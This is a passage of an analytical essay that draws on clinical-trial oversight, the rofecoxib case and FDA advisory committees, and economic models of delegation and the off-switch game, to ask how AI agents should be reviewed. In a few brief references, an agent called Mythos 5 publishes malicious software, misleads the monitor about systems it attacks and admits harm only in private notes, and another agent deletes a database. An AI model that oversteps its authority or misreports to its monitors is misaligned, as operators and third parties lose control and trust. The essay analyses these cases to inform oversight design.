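A board that looks at the results repeatedly needs stopping rules written in advance. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the board would stop the trial for any difference that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The risk of stopping by mistake is 5% with one look and about 14% with five. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming devised a common solution, in which the board requires much stronger evidence to stop at early looks than at later ones. With five looks, the 5% cutoff is replaced by one of about 0.0005% at the first look, rising to 4% at the last, which keeps the overall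 risk at 5%.

Many monitoring boards will stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they require to stop one for benefit. This makes them more likely to abandon a useful drug by mistake and less likely to leave participants on a dangerous one. A board can use statistics to estimate how often each mistake will happen, but not how much worse one is than the other.

The FEAST trial shows that a monitoring board can find harm that experts have missed. The trial compared rapid infusions of fluid with no rapid infusion in African children who were in shock from severe infections. *Informed consent in paediatric critical care research* notes that critics questioned whether there was equipoise, because most clinicians in richer countries regarded the infusions as the treatment of choice. *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children with Severe Infection* (Maitland et al., 2011) reports that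 10.5% of the 2,097 children who had the infusions died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of the 1,044 who did not. The board recommended stopping recruitment after 3,141 of a planned 3,600 children had joined the main part of the trial.

Among 30 children treated by one doctor, on average about three would have died with the infusions and two without, a difference too small for the doctor to notice. Stopping the trial early probably saved about ten of the children who would otherwise have joined. But by then, about 68 more children had died in the infusion groups than would have died at the death rate of the group without infusions. A monitoring board learns from harm that has already happened, so it can limit the damage from a bad estimate but cannot prevent the first injuries.

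### The regulator's benefit-risk review

The FDA weighs the completed evidence under a framework that Congress required in 2012. The agency's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) divides the review into four topics: the condition, the other treatments available, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how doctors could manage them. For each topic, FDA staff record the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions. They then write an overall assessment. A critic who accepts the evidence but rejects the decision can therefore see where the disagreement begins.

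The framework has no formula for how many liver injuries are acceptable per stroke prevented. A risk that staff would accept in a drug for a fatal cancer may be far too high in a headache drug, or in another cancer drug once a safer one exists. Approval can come with conditions, such as a label warning, limits on who may prescribe the drug, or a further study after it goes on sale.

An ethics committee mostly reads the sponsor's account of the evidence, while FDA statisticians receive data on individual patients and can repeat the analysis themselves. The agency's incentives aren't neutral either. Drug companies' fees pay for much of its drug review, which could push it toward approval. But patients injured by a bad drug are easier to identify than patients who die because a good drug arrived late, so the fear of visible mistakes could push the agency toward refusal.

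### How optimistic insiders are

The people who give or develop a treatment know it best, but their estimates tend to err in its favour. *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2017) reviewed 48 studies with 13,011 clinicians. Where the studies compared clinicians' estimates with a correct figure, most participants correctly estimated the benefit for only three of 28 outcomes and the harm for nine of 69.

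When most clinicians made the same error, it was usually an optimistic one. Among outcomes for which the studies reported the direction of error, most clinicians overestimated the benefit for seven of 22 and underestimated it for two. Most underestimated the harm for 20 of 58 and overestimated it for three. For the remaining outcomes, no single kind of error had a majority, so the review does not show that clinicians are optimistic about everything.

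A later survey, *GPs’ understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, found instead that British family doctors overestimated both benefits and harms. The researchers suggest that family doctors see more side effects because they treat the same patients for years. If so, feedback can make people less complacent about harm without making their estimates accurate. The paper also cites a survey in which 90% of liver transplant surgeons overestimated the chance that a transplanted liver would still be working after three years.

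Those clinicians mostly used treatments that others had developed. *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results* (Djulbegovic et al., 2011) studied people closer to a sponsor's position, the investigators who planned 359 large cancer trials backed by the US National Cancer Institute. To decide how many patients to recruit, investigators have to state the effect they expect. Their expectations matched the results in only 17% of the trials. The median ratio of expected to observed effect was 1.34 in trials that reached a clear result and 1.86 in those that did not. These trials were publicly funded, so a company's hope of profit cannot explain most of the gap. Investigators may also have exaggerated on purpose, since a trial with a larger expected effect needs fewer patients and is easier to fund.

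### The rofecoxib case

The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. It was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck's VIGOR trial compared it with one of these, naproxen, in 8,076 people with arthritis. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in 2000 in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of the people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen.

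The article presented this as a lower risk with naproxen rather than a higher risk with rofecoxib. Both descriptions fit the numbers, but the first suggests that naproxen prevented heart attacks, while the second suggests that rofecoxib caused them. For rofecoxib to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show which explanation was right.

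In 2005, the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, reported that the count also left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. Including them raised the total from 17 to 20, compared with four in the naproxen group. The academic authors replied that the three had happened after the planned cut-off date. The editors later found that Merck had set the cut-off for heart problems a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, which gave the trial more time to record the drug's benefit than its harm.

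Merck's trials of rofecoxib in people with Alzheimer's disease or memory loss provide stronger evidence. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment*, used company documents disclosed in lawsuits. In April 2001, Merck's own analysis of two trials found 34 deaths among 1,069 people given rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 given a placebo, including deaths after people had stopped treatment. In July, the company sent the FDA a report that counted only deaths during treatment or soon after, with 29 in the rofecoxib group and 17 in the placebo group.

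Counting only deaths during treatment can be reasonable, because a death long after someone stops a drug may have nothing to do with it. But it can also hide harm if people stop because the drug has made them ill. Merck could choose which count to use after seeing both results, while the FDA had only one of them. In December 2001, when the FDA asked about the deaths, Merck did not take the matter to an ethics committee, and one of the trials was continuing without a monitoring board. Psaty and Kronmal had been consultants for people suing Merck, and Merck rejected their criticism, but the death counts came from the company.

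VIGOR did have a monitoring board. According to a timeline by the American broadcaster NPR, its members saw in late 1999 that roughly twice as many people had serious heart problems or died on rofecoxib as on naproxen. They let the trial continue and asked Merck for a plan to analyse the heart results. The board had unblinded data and could recommend stopping the trial. But the trial was designed to measure stomach problems, and because it had no placebo group, the board faced the same ambiguity about naproxen.

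The FDA discussed the heart risk with outside advisers in February 2001 and changed the label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after the monitoring board of a third trial, which compared rofecoxib with placebo, recommended stopping the trial. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that, among 2,586 participants, 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or similar events. The deciding evidence came from comparing rofecoxib with placebo, so naproxen could not confuse the result, and this mattered more than how many people had looked at the earlier data.

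### What outside reviewers miss

Ethics committees have less reason than a sponsor to understate risk, but they may not agree on what the risk is. Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004), in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?*, telephoned 188 heads of American boards and asked each to classify the risk of the same procedures for a healthy child. For an allergy skin test, 23% chose minimal risk, 43% a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% more than a minor increase. A board's answer can decide whether a study goes ahead, because a healthy child who gains nothing from a procedure may normally face no more than minimal risk.

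All the heads were asked about the same procedure, so differences between studies cannot explain the split. But they answered alone and without a full protocol, and a board's discussion might have corrected some of their answers. It is unclear whether they disagreed about how often skin tests hurt children or about what "minor" means. Requiring boards to write down the probability and severity of harm before classifying the risk would at least show which of these they disagreed about.

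Committees also depend on the people they review. *Risk Assessment of Medical Study Procedures in the Documents Submitted* notes that members judge risk from what they can extract from the researchers' own protocol. Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues (2018), in *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures*, examined 109 brochures that sponsors had submitted for early trials and that three German committees had approved. The brochures described 708 animal and laboratory studies of whether the treatment might work.

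Fewer than 5% of those studies were reported to have used basic protections against error, such as random assignment or an assessor who did not know which animals had been treated. For 89% of the studies, the brochure cited no published report that a committee could check. Only 6% of the studies found no effect, and in 82% of the brochures every study was positive. Researchers may have taken precautions that the sponsor did not mention, and some of the treatments may really have worked. The committees could not tell whether either was true, but they approved the trials anyway. Similarly, the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the model's account of the systems the model was attacking.

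Searching the published literature would not have filled all the gaps, at least for harm. Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li warn in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* (2021) that published trial reports include limited information about harms and are not a sound basis for conclusions about them.

Committees also differ in how they work. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* describes a study of elderly patients that involved only a pamphlet and a questionnaire, yet faced very different requirements and delays across 11 European countries. Some of the variation came from differences in national law. The paper also attributes it to the lack of a structured way to analyse risk, which component analysis is meant to supply. A structured method would make committees easier to compare, but it could not correct a brochure that left out the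 failed experiments.

### The FDA's outside advisers in 2025 and 2026

For difficult decisions, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to discuss a drug in public and vote on it. The vote does not bind the agency. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* cites a 2023 study in which the FDA agreed with 97% of votes in favour and 67% of votes against. In 2021, the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although its advisers thought the drug did little for the disease.

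In September 2025, George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to end committee meetings on individual drugs. He said they were a lot of work, and redundant now that the agency was publishing its letters explaining why it refused to approve drugs. He preferred to consult outsiders on general questions, such as which measure of improvement to use in trials for a muscle disease. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, objected that the agency uses the meetings to get advice before it decides, and writes the letters only afterwards.

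Tidmarsh's proposal has some merit, because experts who choose a measure for a whole class of drugs cannot easily favour one company. But nobody outside the agency would then check how it applied the measure to a particular drug. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner who defended the meetings, once suggested that committees discuss drugs without voting on them. The agency would still hear outsiders' estimates, and the decision would stay with the people accountable for it.

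The FDA's advisory committee meetings had already become rarer. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the investment bank Jefferies counted seven in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024. The FDA went against three of the seven votes, or 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. If the underlying rate had stayed at 16%, three or more disagreements in seven would happen about 9% of the time, so the figures are weak evidence of a change in attitude. In two of the three disagreements, the FDA granted approval after a negative vote.

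Tidmarsh resigned in November 2025, and the meetings resumed on 30 April 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. A meeting in July showed what outsiders can add. The company Capricor wanted approval for a cell therapy for heart damage in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Capricor had changed its latest trial's main measure and parts of the analysis after the last patient's final visit, according to Rao (2026) in *The FDA AdComm Reboot*. The trial had looked like a success, but the result was no longer statistically significant when FDA staff used the plan from before the trial began. The committee voted 9 to 3 that the trial had not shown that the treatment worked for the heart condition.

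Rao thinks returning to the first plan was too conservative for a rare and devastating disease, and notes that the FDA had received the later versions without objecting. Capricor's changes may have been sensible, but the advisers noticed that the result depended on how the analysis treated a few patients. Even when nobody suspects bad faith, a fixed plan guards against an analyst choosing, after the trial, whichever reasonable method gives the most favorable result.

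An agency that picks its own advisers can get the answer it wants while appearing to consult outsiders. In June 2026, Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that the FDA had chosen some people who promote peptides for an upcoming meeting on them. Peptides are a group of unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The panel narrowly backed broader use of four of them, despite what Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, calls a lack of substantive evidence of benefit and safety.

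Excluding obvious conflicts may leave less obvious ones. In April 2025, the FDA limited drug company employees' membership of its advisory committees and promised a larger role for patients and caregivers. But *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026) describes research that found frequent ties between patient and consumer representatives and organisations that drug companies fund. At some meetings, more than half of the representatives had such ties, according to RAPS's *Study*. The ties do not prove that anyone's vote changed, and patient groups often have few other sources of money.

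The FDA also needs enough people with the right knowledge. A former FDA official told BioSpace, in *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*, that the committee that reviewed Capricor's therapy had only four standing members shortly before the July meeting. The FDA (2026) began a national search for new advisers in September. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency has more than 1,000 vacancies after a mass departure of staff in 2025. Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Sara Brenner is replacing Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner, a post he had held only since Marty Makary resigned in May.

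### What carries over to agents

Companies could adopt the separate assessment of procedures almost unchanged. Suppose an agent fixing a fault in a customer database proposes to copy all the records to an outside service for testing. The value of the repair should not count in favour of the copying if the agent could test the repair on invented records. A reviewer that judges only the plan as a whole may miss this. Judging each step requires knowing what else would achieve the same purpose.

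The rule on changes to a trial would also suit agents. An operator could approve a plan and let the agent follow it, but require a new review before the agent uses any system or method outside the plan. The exception for immediate hazards should cover only steps that reduce harm, such as closing a connection that is leaking data. Mythos 5 would have needed a new review before publishing anything in a public repository.

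A monitoring board for agents would need results from many operators. An operator that allows 20 file deletions a year would expect fewer than one loss even if each deletion had a 3% chance of causing one, so it could not tell a good agent from a bad one. A developer or outside body with records from 1,000 such operators would expect about 40 losses if the chance were 0.2% and 600 if it were 3%. To act as a monitoring board, the developer or outside body would also need the power to suspend the agent, or a commitment by operators to act on its advice.

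Operators could agree on a simple stopping rule, such as suspending deletions at the seventh loss in 1,000. If the agent's estimate of 0.2% is right, there is less than a 0.5% chance of reaching that limit. If the true probability were 3%, the seventh loss would come after about 230 deletions on average. At 40,000 dollars each, the seven losses would still have cost 280,000 dollars. The rule would be useless against a single disaster such as the deletion of PocketOS's database.

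Ethics committees and regulators may spend weeks or months on one decision, which is too slow for reviewing an agent's individual actions. They could instead review a type of deployment, such as an agent allowed to delete files in a hospital's archive. Software would then have to enforce the limits they set. A committee that relied on the operator's description of the agent would also be depending on information from the party seeking approval, as it does when it relies on a trial sponsor's brochure.

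Consent is harder to carry over to AI agents. A trial participant can hear about the risks, refuse and leave later, but a stranger whose records an agent exposes may never know that the agent exists. An operator's consent covers only its own losses, as the PocketOS case showed. Under the American rule, ethics committees are also supposed to ignore possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, such as its effects on public policy. They can concentrate on the participants partly because other bodies deal with the wider consequences. A reviewer acting for third parties would have to consider people outside the operator's business from the start, and could not treat their silence as agreement.

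## Whether the better-informed party should decide

The party that knows most about an action often has the strongest reason to want it approved. A drug's sponsor knows more about the drug than the ethics committee does, and an agent has usually read more of the files than the user who approves its commands. Economists and computer scientists have used simple mathematical models to work out when the better-informed party should decide and when it should only advise. Their answers depend heavily on the assumptions, especially about how often the less-informed party makes mistakes and how much the two parties' aims differ.

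### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent with three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person either allows it or switches the agent off. The agent's only goal is to serve this person, but only the person knows for sure what the action is worth to them.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 on average. If the agent instead waits for a person who always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which yields 0.9 × 10, or 9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never loses by deferring to such a person, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. It gains because it learns about what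 the person wants from their decision, and it gives up nothing by waiting.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and the value of asking them depends on which mistakes they make.

| Who decides | Good actions allowed | Bad actions stopped | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, acting at once | 100% | 0% | 7.00 |
| A perfect reviewer | 100% | 100% | 9.00 |
| A reviewer like a typical user | 97% | 13.6% | 7.00 |
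| A reviewer like a good reviewer model | 99.6% | 89% | 8.74 |

The rates in the last two rows are only illustrative. The shares of bad actions come from Anthropic's comparison of paid testers with its reviewer model, and the shares of good actions are based on separate records of ordinary use. With these rates, the user gains 0.272 by stopping bad actions and loses 0.270 by refusing good ones, so asking is worth almost nothing even before counting the user's time. An agent that put the chance of harm below about 10% would do better not to ask this user. The equivalent threshold for the reviewer model is about 0.2%.

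An agent's reason to defer therefore depends on its own estimate of the risk. If it wrongly believed that only one action in 1,000 was bad, it would skip even the reviewer model, and would lose an average of 1.74 per action if the true rate were one in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when the person is fallible, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. Mythos 5 had little uncertainty left about what the person wanted when it published its malicious software.

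Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. To study less extreme cases, they assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. The chance that a person allows an action worth *U* is 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. Under this formula, someone who allowed 97% of actions worth +10 would stop about 99.9% of those worth −20. Anthropic's testers stopped far fewer, so the formula poorly describes people who approve out of habit.

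The same analysis gives a formula for how much an agent gains by deferring to a person, if the agent's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve. The gain is the variance of that belief times how sharply the person's decision responds to the action's value, minus the size of the agent's average estimate times the chance that the person overrules it. If a user always clicks "approve", the decision does not respond to the action's value, so the agent gains nothing by asking, however uncertain it is.

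### When obedience costs value

An agent that asks for instructions must also decide whether to follow them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares an agent that obeys every order with one that uses all the orders so far to infer what the person seems to value, then does whatever best serves those values. If the second agent's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well on average as the obedient agent, and better if the person sometimes gives mistaken orders. The more error-prone the person is, the more the agent eventually gains by departing from orders, although it learns more slowly because the orders are weaker evidence.

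An agent can lose its advantage over a blindly obedient one if its model leaves out something the person cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that might matter to the person, an agent whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient agent. An agent whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

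Suppose a user knows about a lawsuit and therefore orders an agent tidying an archive to keep a large folder that nobody has opened for years. If the agent considers only storage fees and how recently anyone opened each file, it cannot explain the order, so it may treat the order as a mistake and delete the folder.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the agent to detect such gaps. It obeys the first ten orders, and after each one it checks whether any set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. If the model is complete, it should nearly always find one. If it often finds none, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, when the model was missing features, this agent did better than one that always trusted its model, and it did about as well when none were missing. But ten orders about routine files would not reveal that the agent knows nothing about lawsuits.

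Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The case for obedience is probably strongest for orders to stop, because an agent that wrongly obeys one can usually finish the task later, while an agent that wrongly ignores one may do something irreversible.

### An adviser who wants a different outcome

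So far the agent has had no aims of its own. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that, under standard assumptions, an adviser who knows more than the person deciding but prefers a different outcome reports only a range in which the truth lies. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through the simplest case, with financial advisers in mind.

The same calculation applies to an agent that buys computing time for an operator. The right amount to spend, *x*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 dollars, and only the agent knows *x*. The operator wants to spend exactly *x*, while the agent prefers *x* plus a fixed bias, perhaps because its training rewarded it for finishing quickly. Each side's loss is the square of the difference, in thousands of dollars, between the amount spent and the amount it prefers.

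Suppose the bias is 100 dollars, or 0.1 on this scale. If the operator believed exact reports, the agent would ask for 100 dollars too much. An operator who expected this would subtract 100 dollars, and the agent would then add 200. The operator therefore can't rely on exact reports, but can rely on a vaguer one. The agent reports only whether the right amount is below or above 300 dollars, and the operator spends the middle of that range, which is 150 dollars for "below" and 650 for "above". When the right amount is exactly 300 dollars, the agent would like to spend 400, which is 250 dollars from either choice, so it has no reason to prefer one report over the other. It prefers to say "below" for any smaller amount and "above" for any larger one. A third category would require a bias of less than about 83 dollars.

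The table shows the operator's average loss under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Bias of 0.1 | Bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The operator decides with no advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The operator decides after the agent's best report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The agent decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The agent decides within the best spending limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With the smaller bias, the operator does better by letting the agent decide, even though it overspends by 100 dollars every time, than by deciding from a vague report. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the agent's reports are no longer credible enough to be useful, but delegating is still better than deciding without advice until the bias reaches about 0.29.

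The operator does best in both cases by setting a limit in advance and letting the agent choose freely below it. The best limit is 900 dollars for the smaller bias and 700 for the larger. With the larger bias, the limit cuts the loss by about a third compared with deciding without advice. To set the limit well, the operator has to know the bias but not the right amount in any particular case. Sandboxes and narrow login permissions work in much the same way.

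These results depend on the assumption that spending 100 dollars too much is no worse than spending 100 dollars too little. With deletions or leaks, going too far is usually much worse than not going far enough. If overspending counted 25 times as much as underspending for the operator, delegating at a bias of 0.1 would produce a loss of 0.25, while an operator with no information who spent a cautious 167 dollars would lose only 0.23.

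The operator must also be able to correct for bias in the agent's reports. Ottaviani considers an adviser who cannot tell whether a client will discount its advice or take it literally. If half the clients are of each kind, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 exaggerates by 0.2. The sceptical clients subtract the exaggeration and learn the exact truth, while the trusting ones lose 0.04, four times what they would lose if everyone were trusting. If agents adapt their requests to a mixture of careful and careless users, those who approve requests without reading them could be in the same position as the trusting clients.

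### Approval as a yes-or-no decision

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, extended the case for delegation beyond this example, finding that the person in charge should delegate to a better-informed agent as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to that person's uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. Approval prompts are vetoes, so this finding counts against them.

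But an approval prompt offers only two answers, and this changes the result. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies projects that are either good or bad. Suppose the user gains 10 from a good action and loses 20 from a bad one, so they should approve only if the chance that it is good exceeds two-thirds. An agent trained to value a good action at 20, with the same loss from a bad one, would recommend any action whose chance of being good is above one-half. A user with no information of their own still does best to follow every recommendation if more than two-thirds of the recommended actions are good. Taking the agent's advice then has the same result as delegating to it. If the agent is so biased that the share falls below two-thirds, the user does better to refuse every action.

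A user who has their own information does better to keep the decision. In the model, such a user follows the agent when their own evidence is inconclusive and overrules it when that evidence is strong. This works better than letting the agent decide the difficult cases, because an agent can convey more through advice than through a yes or no. It also works better than requiring both parties to vote yes. An agent that knows the user must also agree can be less careful with its own vote, which is a reason to worry about any arrangement where two reviewers rely on each other.

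Garfagnini and colleagues also cite a 2007 model by Marino in which a veto can be better than delegation even when the bias is small, because it discourages the agent from proposing poor projects. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether vetoes are better in general, but it does suggest giving them to people who know something the agent does not.

### Formal and real authority

A party can have the right to decide without controlling the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control real authority. In their model, a supervisor and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the supervisor succeeds, they pick the project they prefer, but if they learn nothing, they approve whatever the subordinate proposes because their own uninformed choice could be worse.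 In that case, the subordinate has real authority.

Suppose the best project is worth 10 to the supervisor. The subordinate always knows the options, and proposes that project 70% of the time and a worthless one otherwise. A supervisor who never investigates gets 7 on average. A supervisor who investigates 5% of the proposals gets 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 7, or 7.15, before counting the effort of investigating. Both have the same formal authority, but the subordinate makes nearly all the decisions for both. A user who approves an agent's commands without reading them is like the supervisor who never investigates.

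Supervisors investigate less when they oversee many people or when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in this, because employees put more effort into finding good projects when their boss is less likely to overrule them. They conclude that the best-run firms keep their managers somewhat overloaded. That advantage probably does not carry over to software agents, which have no obvious reason to search less carefully when a user might overrule them. An operator overloaded with hundreds of agents therefore loses control and gains little in return.

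Approving everything is sensible in the basic model only because even the worst proposal leaves the supervisor no worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that a supervisor who knows one option is harmful can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the proposal is not the harmful one. The supervisor must be able to check the proof easily, so the subordinate's assurance is not enough. An operator could use this rule without understanding each command, for example by refusing every deletion unless separate software confirms that a recent backup exists.

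The supervisor can also use what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, letting the subordinate start work and intervening only if continuing would cause a greater loss than reversing course. This preserves more of the supervisor's control than full delegation and takes less attention than prior approval. But it depends on being able to reverse the project, and PocketOS's database was deleted in seconds.

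### What bias means for a trained model

In the economic models, the adviser has a fixed preference, knows the truth and chooses what to report. None of these assumptions may hold for a language model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with the people it serves, unlike an employee who wants a bigger office. Misalignment arises because designers cannot specify in advance a reward that encourages the right behaviour in every situation. On this view, a model's bias is the gap between what its training rewarded and what the person deciding would want. Anthropic probably widened that gap when it dropped the training tasks that rewarded Mythos 5 for accepting failure.

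Such a gap could lead the model to report something other than its own sound estimate, as Sobel and Crawford's adviser does, or it could skew the estimate itself. A stable skew would be easy to correct. If an agent always asked for 100 dollars too much and did not react to being corrected, the operator could subtract 100 dollars to get the right figure. The problem is hard only when the adviser adjusts its reports in response to the correction.

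The evidence on current models fits neither case neatly. The skew in Mythos 5's estimates depended heavily on whether the model was in the middle of the task, so no single correction would work. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm in a private note, which looks a little like strategic reporting.

Delegating to an agent carries a larger expected loss when the size of its bias is uncertain. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the expected loss is the average of 0.01 and 0.25, or 0.13, compared with 0.09 for a known bias of 0.3. Averaging over many models or situations does not reduce this loss, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. Garfagnini and colleagues note that advice can be better than delegation when the adviser's bias is uncertain, which reverses the result for a small, known bias. An operator therefore has a reason to keep the decision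 at least until it has measured how the agent behaves in a new kind of task.

The agent also influences what evidence is available, because it chooses which files to open and which tests to run. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* examines an expert who decides what to investigate. With full authority over the decision, the expert learns only what serves its own aims. If it has to persuade someone else, it expects that person to discount self-serving evidence, so under some conditions it gathers information that is equally useful to both. Withholding the decision from the agent might therefore improve the evidence as well as the choice, if agents respond to such incentives at all.

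An operator can also consult a second adviser. Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who can consult an aligned adviser with poor information, a more biased one with better information, or both. A reviewer model that sees only the agent's commands resembles the aligned adviser, and the agent resembles the better-informed one. Consulting only one of them can be better than consulting both if consultation is even slightly burdensome.

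### Many actions and people outside the game

Most of these models cover a single decision, while agents make thousands. In the off-switch game, asking carries no penalty, and the person is as alert on the thousandth request as on the first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that when an agent has more actions available, more value is lost in making it willing to defer. They add that if the agent could learn about the person's wishes in other ways, it might disable its off switch, gather that information and then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated decisions to future work.

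A more basic gap is that these models measure value only to whoever is in charge. Suppose every action worth +10 to the operator also harms strangers by 15. A perfect reviewer working for the operator would still allow all of these actions. The operator would gain 9 on average and the strangers would lose 13.5. An agent that learned its values from the operator's orders would do the same, because it could not learn from them about a loss the operator does not care about. The strangers' losses are what Milli and colleagues call a missing feature, but the test of the first ten orders would not detect it, since the agent's model would fit those orders perfectly.

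Counting third parties' losses can also change who should decide. Suppose an agent chooses how much customer data to share with an outside service, on a scale from 0 to 1. The customers want to share *x*, the operator wants *x* + 0.2, and the agent prefers *x* + 0.1 because its developer trained it to give some weight to third parties. If each party's loss is the squared distance from its preferred amount, the customers lose 0.04 when a fully informed operator decides and 0.01 when the agent does. They would therefore prefer that the agent decide, but an operator that knew *x* would rather decide for itself.

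Firms face a milder version of this problem when one division's choices affect the others. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies tend to keep such decisions, including advertising and bargaining with unions, at headquarters, which bears the consequences for the whole firm. An operator's headquarters does not bear strangers' losses, so moving the decision there would not protect them. Liability could make the operator take those losses into account, but some legal scholars whom Aghion and Tirole cite would hold a parent company less responsible the more activities it oversees, because it has less real control over each. Under that rule, the operators that run the most agents with the least supervision would be held least responsible for the harm their agents cause.

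## Measuring whether harm estimates are accurate

In the off-switch game, the value of asking a reviewer depends on how often the reviewer is wrong. An operator can test any estimator, whether a person, an agent or an outside body, by recording the probabilities it gives before each action and comparing them with what happens. This works well for common events such as failed tasks, but much less well for rare harm.

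### Scoring a forecast

One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0. Lower scores are better. An estimator that gives a 10% chance of harm scores 0.01 (0.1²) if no harm follows and 0.81 (0.9²) if harm follows.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster expects its best score only when it reports what it believes. The Brier score, where lower is better, has this property. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster reports *r*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and makes the second zero by reporting *q*.

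For rare harms, however, the Brier score barely penalizes an estimate that is far too low. If the true probability is 3%, a correct estimate gets an average score of 0.029, and an estimate of 0.2% adds only 0.0008 to that, or less than 3%. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is more sensitive. The same mistake makes the average score about 40% worse, and a forecaster that gives 0% to a harm that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding how heavily to penalize underestimates of rare harms.

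An estimator can also score well because it is calibrated, even if it can't rank actions by risk. Suppose one of ten deletions destroys a needed file. An estimator that gives every deletion a 10% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, but it doesn't help decide which deletion to stop. Another estimator gives the harmful deletion 60% and the other nine 30% each. Its probabilities are much too high on average and it scores slightly worse, at 0.097, but it ranks the harmful deletion as the most dangerous. An operator with enough past records could correct the second estimator's probabilities, but correcting the first's would still leave every deletion with the same probability.

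### Models' forecasts of their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured both qualities on 100 difficult programming tasks. After an agent wrote a fix, a separate agent running on the same model read it and estimated the chance that it worked. The ranking score below uses the same scale as the self-attribution experiments, where guessing scores 0.5.

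| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than any of the three models.

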